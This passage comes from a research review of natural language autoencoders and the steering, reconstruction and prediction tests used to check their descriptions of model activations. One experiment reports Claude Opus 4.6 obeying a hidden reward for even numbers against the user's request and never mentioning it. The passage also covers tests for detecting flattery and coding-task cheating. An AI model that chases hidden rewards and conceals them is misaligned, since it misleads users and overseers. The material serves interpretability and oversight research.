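With this constant, the judge's score accounts for about half of the variation in the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the descriptions were less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations.

One example shows the vagueness that led them to keep this phase short. The text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while an NLA trained with an accuracy reward throughout described a "likely university setting", which is true but omits most of what a reader would want to know. With only 50 rounds of the new reward, the judge's vagueness score rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

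Training with a simpler reward suggests that NLAs don't need so many false details. The NLA that described Qwen3.6-27B was rewarded for names, numbers and similar details that appear in the text. Over 800 steps, the share of such details rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, and the FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. The verbalizer could therefore replace many false details with real ones without harming the reconstruction. But the reward checked only for exact matches, so a real name in a false statement would still have earned credit.

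Rewards of this kind can't improve the claims that are hardest to check. Bazzani and Mossing's judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, because nothing in the text could confirm them. Lek and colleagues also warn that rewarding agreement with the text would favor information about the text over information available only from the activation. A verbalizer might learn to guess more accurately about the text without getting better at reporting the activation.

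### Making the model easier to read

Dingeto's solution changes the model that the NLA describes. The method, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds simple linear predictors to the model during training. Each predictor reads an activation and tries to recover a chosen fact about the text, such as the place in a story. The model then minimizes

loss = next-word loss + *w* × predictors' loss

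where *w* sets how much the predictors matter. This encourages the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple decoder can read.

When Dingeto trained a model so that its activations resembled their reconstructions, the training removed information from the activations, because anything the reconstructor couldn't recover counted as an error.

With RECAP, the artificial stories no longer produced codes in any of five runs, and the model's next-word loss rose by only 0.001. The new description of Mia's story correctly put her in a forest with a compass, and it scored 0.99. Flipping her name, the forest or the compass lowered the score by 0.32 or 0.33, so the reconstruction needed all three details, which were also true. The claim that she would juggle was also true, but it was a lucky guess among eight activities, and flipping it had no effect.

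The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. RECAP raised the share of true words in the NLA's descriptions from 6% to 44%. False wording that the reconstruction needed became less common but did not disappear. The share of words that the reconstruction needed was still 33 percentage points higher than the share that were true, compared with 42 points without RECAP.

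A simple decoder was more reliable than the descriptions. Given one true and one false claim from the NLA, a newly trained decoder scored the true one higher 96.5% of the time with RECAP and 82.3% without it.

Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing the replacements that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. These replacements lowered the score by only 0.022, compared with 0.173 for random false words, so the score would be poor at detecting false claims written to fool it. The decoder still rated the true word above the false one 95.2% of the time with RECAP, but only 50.8% of the time without it, which is no better than chance.

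The protection covers only the chosen content. For words that the predictors hadn't trained on, the decoder did no better with RECAP than without it. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP also needs labels for whatever it makes readable. Labels are easy to get for words in a text, but a developer who wanted to make a hidden goal readable would first need examples where the goal was already known.

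## Does the model's behavior depend on what a claim describes?

To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change the state, not just read it. In Dingeto's models, for example, a decoder could recover content that barely affected the output. An NLA offers a way to change the state, because its reconstructor can turn an edited description into an edited activation.

### Steering with an edited description

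Adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs is called steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the vector from a pair of descriptions:

1. Have the verbalizer describe the activation *h* at one token. Call the description *z*.
2. Rewrite the claim of interest to get an edited description, *z*′.
3. Pass both through the reconstructor and subtract: Δ = *ĥ*(*z*′) − *ĥ*(*z*).
4. Add the difference to the model's activation at the same token and layer:

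new activation = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

5. Let the model continue, and compare its output with the usual one.

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation and *α* is the strength. If *α* is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. The subtraction cancels any errors that the two reconstructions share. But the formula keeps only the direction of Δ, so the researchers choose the size of the change, even when the two reconstructions barely differ.

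The rabbit-to-mouse edit, which worked about half the time, removed "rabbit" from the couplet's endings at strengths of 0.5 and above. But fewer than 80% of the completions at those strengths ended in "mouse" or "house", because some of the text became incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This is a harder test because its strength can't be adjusted and it discards everything the description missed. The replacement had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located that model's planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at another layer or extend over several tokens, so a failure at one layer doesn't show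 that the behavior is independent of the plan.

In a second experiment, the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd number. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the code. They averaged the five resulting activation differences and added the average at that token. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

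This edit has an advantage over the couplet's because changing "reward" to "penalty" doesn't directly name the new answer, whereas a vector that simply promoted the word "mouse" would explain the new rhyme. But the model also gives an odd number when there is no reward, so an edit that only weakened the information about the reward could work as well as one that reversed it. The random vector rules out general disturbance, but not this weakening. Deleting every mention of the reward, without adding a penalty, would be a useful further comparison.

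The result is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt, and even numerical details of the computation, affected whether Opus 4.6 chose even numbers in the first place. The setup did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### A push or a belief?

Šekrst and Geld object that the added vector carries the content of the edit. The model may respond to it as it would to a sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. If you tell someone that it's raining and they pick up an umbrella, you learn that they respond to news of rain, but not what they believed about the weather before you spoke. The vector could be changing a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning toward certain outputs, and all three would respond to the steering in the same direction.

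The objection is right that a successful edit shows the model responds to the new content, not that the original description was true. The objection matters less for the couplet, because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a rhyme plan in Haiku 3.5 by other methods. It matters most for hidden beliefs, where there may be no other evidence.

One could test the objection by adding the same vector in a context where the original claim is false. For example, one could add the rabbit-to-mouse vector while the model completes a poem that gives it no reason to plan for "rabbit". If the model wrote "mouse" just as often there, the success in the original couplet would be weak evidence of what the model had been planning.

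### Removing a state and inserting it

The rabbit-to-mouse edit takes one idea out and puts another in, so it can't show which change did the work. Necessity and sufficiency need separate tests. For a claim *c* in a description *z*:

necessity: does the behavior disappear with *h* + *ĥ*(*z* without *c*) − *ĥ*(*z*)?

sufficiency: does the behavior appear with *h*₀ + *ĥ*(*z*₀ with *c*) − *ĥ*(*z*₀)?

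Here *h*₀ and *z*₀ are the activation and description from a neutral context. For the couplet, the first test would delete every mention of the rabbit without suggesting another animal. The second would take a poem that doesn't call for a plan to end with "rabbit" and add one.

The closest published experiment is in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which uses edited descriptions to steer how a model reasons about math problems. Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and applied it at paragraph breaks. The last paragraph of each description predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph either with a prediction that the model would double-check its work (the doubt edit) or with a prediction that it would carry on (the continue edit).

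Each edit acted at a single paragraph break, with a strength of 0.25. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt, marked by words such as "Wait". It covers 200 breaks of each kind.

| Added at the break | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" | Before an ordinary paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random vector of the same length | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Doubt edit | 96.7% | 35.1% |
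| Continue edit | 74.2% | 6.5% |

The doubt edit before ordinary paragraphs is close to a sufficiency test. It made doubt about four times as common, while the random vector did not raise it. The continue edit before "Wait" is close to a necessity test, and it lowered doubt by about 20 points more than the random vector did. Neither test is clean, because the continue edit inserts a new prediction as well as removing the old one, and a paragraph break in the middle of a math solution is hardly a neutral context. The model also still expressed doubt about three quarters of the time after the continue edit, perhaps because other tokens and layers carried the same information or because the edit was weak. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

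The unedited descriptions contained relevant information. In a separate comparison, 43.6% of them mentioned "Wait" when the next paragraph began with that word, compared with 1.7% before an ordinary paragraph. But Vitenko did not test whether the edits would work without the verbalizer's descriptions. The reconstructor might produce much the same vector from two handwritten texts, one about checking and one about continuing. If so, the edits' success would show that the reconstructor can produce useful vectors, not that the verbalizer had described the state correctly. One of the edited descriptions quoted a sentence that was not in the model's reasoning.

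The rest of the study suggests that the edits act as a push. Vitenko averaged the continue edits from 35 breaks in a single solution and added that direction at paragraph breaks in other problems, without describing the activations there. On the full GSM8K test, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across four model sizes. Random vectors of the same length did not shorten the reasoning. The effect is therefore specific to this direction, but it doesn't depend on a correct description of the state being changed.

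The wording of an edit also did not fully predict its effect. Reversing the averaged direction at a strength of 0.25 nearly doubled the number of doubt paragraphs, from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution. A direction averaged from doubt edits at the same 35 breaks produced no clear increase at any strength, although those edits were explicitly worded to produce doubt. Vitenko suggests that the activations just before a doubt paragraph may already have contained most of what the doubt edit would add.

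### Does the model compute from the edited state?

A model can give the expected answer after steering without using the edited state as intended. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task that distinguishes answers that use the edited state as intended from those that don't. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to apply a series of moves to a starting state and write the new state after each move. Part of the state works like a switch whose position depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the switch position stored in the model's activation without changing the written text.

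Suppose the edit turns the switch from off to on. A model that computes from the edited state will write "off" if the next move flips the switch and "on" if the move leaves it alone. A vector that only pushes the model toward "on" would produce "on" in either case.

The main model wrote the state that follows from the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result usually changed to match. They also copied in an activation from another run, where a different move had led to a conflicting result. Under the first set of rules, the model then wrote the result of the current move in 80% of cases and the other run's result in 20%. The model was therefore working from the edited state rather than repeating an answer that came with the edit.

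Only 6% to 13% of a conventional steering vector, measured by squared length, lay in the part of the activation that stored the switch. The vector still produced the desired next state in 64% of cases under the first set of rules, so it would seem to do nearly the same thing if judged by output alone.

Shih and colleagues then examined ordinary language tasks, where nobody knows the update rule. They gave models prompts with scrambled examples of a task, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations. They then tried to restore performance on the task, either with a steering vector or by transplanting the model's own activation from a prompt with correct examples. In the table, a score of 1 equals the improvement from transplanting that activation at the tested layer and every later layer.

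| Change to the model | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, tested layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

In Qwen, the steering vector worked only when it was 77 times as long as the typical natural change, and in Llama only when it was 26 times as long. So steering can succeed without recreating a state the model would reach by itself.

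The comparisons with other directions of the same length are just as relevant to NLA edits. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions, including the vector for a different task, scored 0.612 to 0.665, while a random direction scored 0.175. Beating a random vector is therefore weak evidence that an edit's content matters, and the reward experiment used no other control.

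The language tests covered one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so edited descriptions may behave differently. Still, the couplet results in Opus 4.6 were similar, in that steering at a chosen strength worked and direct replacement did not. The successful replacement in Haiku 3.5 is better evidence that the model used the edited plan, because it didn't use an enlarged vector.

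A stronger test of an NLA claim would use a change no larger than those that occur naturally, and compare it with other meaningful edits of the same length. It would also include a later step whose result depends on the edited state. In the reward experiment, the user could ask for a number with the lowest reward. A model working from the edited state, in which even numbers are penalized, should then give an even number, while a model that was only pushed toward odd numbers would still give an odd one.

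### Replacing part of a model with text

Causal tests of text explanations are older than NLAs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of single neurons in GPT-2 XL. One test checked whether a neuron responded to all the texts its explanation covered and no others. The other intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept named in the explanation to the model's output. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A small effect means that the behavior hardly depended on that neuron, but the explanation may still be right, since other neurons may carry the same information.

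A more demanding test discards the model's internal values and tries to run the model from the explanations, to see whether the text alone is sufficient. EleutherAI, a research group, attempted this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few active features from a large dictionary. A second language model read each feature's short description and the input text, then predicted whether the feature was active, so that the predictions could replace the real values.

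Gemma 2 9B, the model under study, had about 50 of 131,000 features active at a time. The predictions identified fewer than half of the active features. They correctly identified 90% of the inactive ones, but the remaining 10% amounted to about 13,000 false positives per token. EleutherAI estimates that the predictions would have to identify at least 99.9% of inactive features correctly before the model could produce coherent text.

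Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured the damage in a smaller model, Pythia-160M. They replaced one component with a more readable imitation and had Llama 3 8B predict the imitation's features from descriptions of those features. The model's next-word loss rose about as much as when they replaced the component's output with zeros. Zeros are an easy baseline to beat, since Li and Janson found that they did far more harm than a well-chosen constant. The descriptions therefore preserved almost none of the component's contribution.

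Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to vague descriptions. A description such as "words about sports" may be true of a feature and still fit thousands of texts where the feature is inactive, so the descriptions could be correct but far from sufficient for the model's behavior. An NLA describes the whole activation at once, so it avoids false alarms from thousands of separate features. The corresponding test would put the NLA's reconstructions back into the running model at every token and measure the loss.

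### Predicting what the model would do

If a description explains a behavior, it should help a reader predict when the behavior will change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests this with a procedure called CHIVE. An AI agent looks for surprising behavior in a model's answers to real prompts, edits the prompts and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently misled the model.

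The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Another model estimated the probability that each claim was true. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and a tool for reading the studied model's activations. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

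| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them clearly harmed Gemini's predictions. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens described made no difference. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

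The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that caused it, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

Some descriptions did help the predictor. Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and the NLA's descriptions repeated that phrase without mentioning the surrounding code. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake if it saw that piece alone. In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had copied the name of a streamer, "xqc", from an unrelated setting in the prompt, but the descriptions discussed famous streamers,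 so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the setting would have no effect.

CHIVE measures what a reader gains from a description, not how much the model depends on the state described. A claim could describe a state that the behavior depends on and still add nothing to what the reader can learn from the transcript. The predictors also had read-only access, because changing the prompt or steering the model would have amounted to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against inferring causes from descriptions alone, but not against testing causes by editing descriptions.

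Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit with their test of whether a misleading mark had influenced a model's wrong answer. Scores improved only during the first 100 rounds of training. Giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and earlier tokens improved scores on most of their other tests, but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Training might also fail to reward the verbalizer for describing such information, since doing so may not help reconstruct the activation.

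Even so, models may hold more information about their own behavior than current descriptions convey. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate "observer" role and answer questions about its own conduct. On tests such as detecting flattery or detecting cheating on coding tasks, the observer scored 0.907 on the same scale, compared with 0.796 for activation oracles and 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefited from sharing the model's weights. But both also scored below the outside model, which had no such training, so the training may have suited them badly. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison between two 8-billion-parameter models and found that each predicted the other's behavior as well as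 its own.
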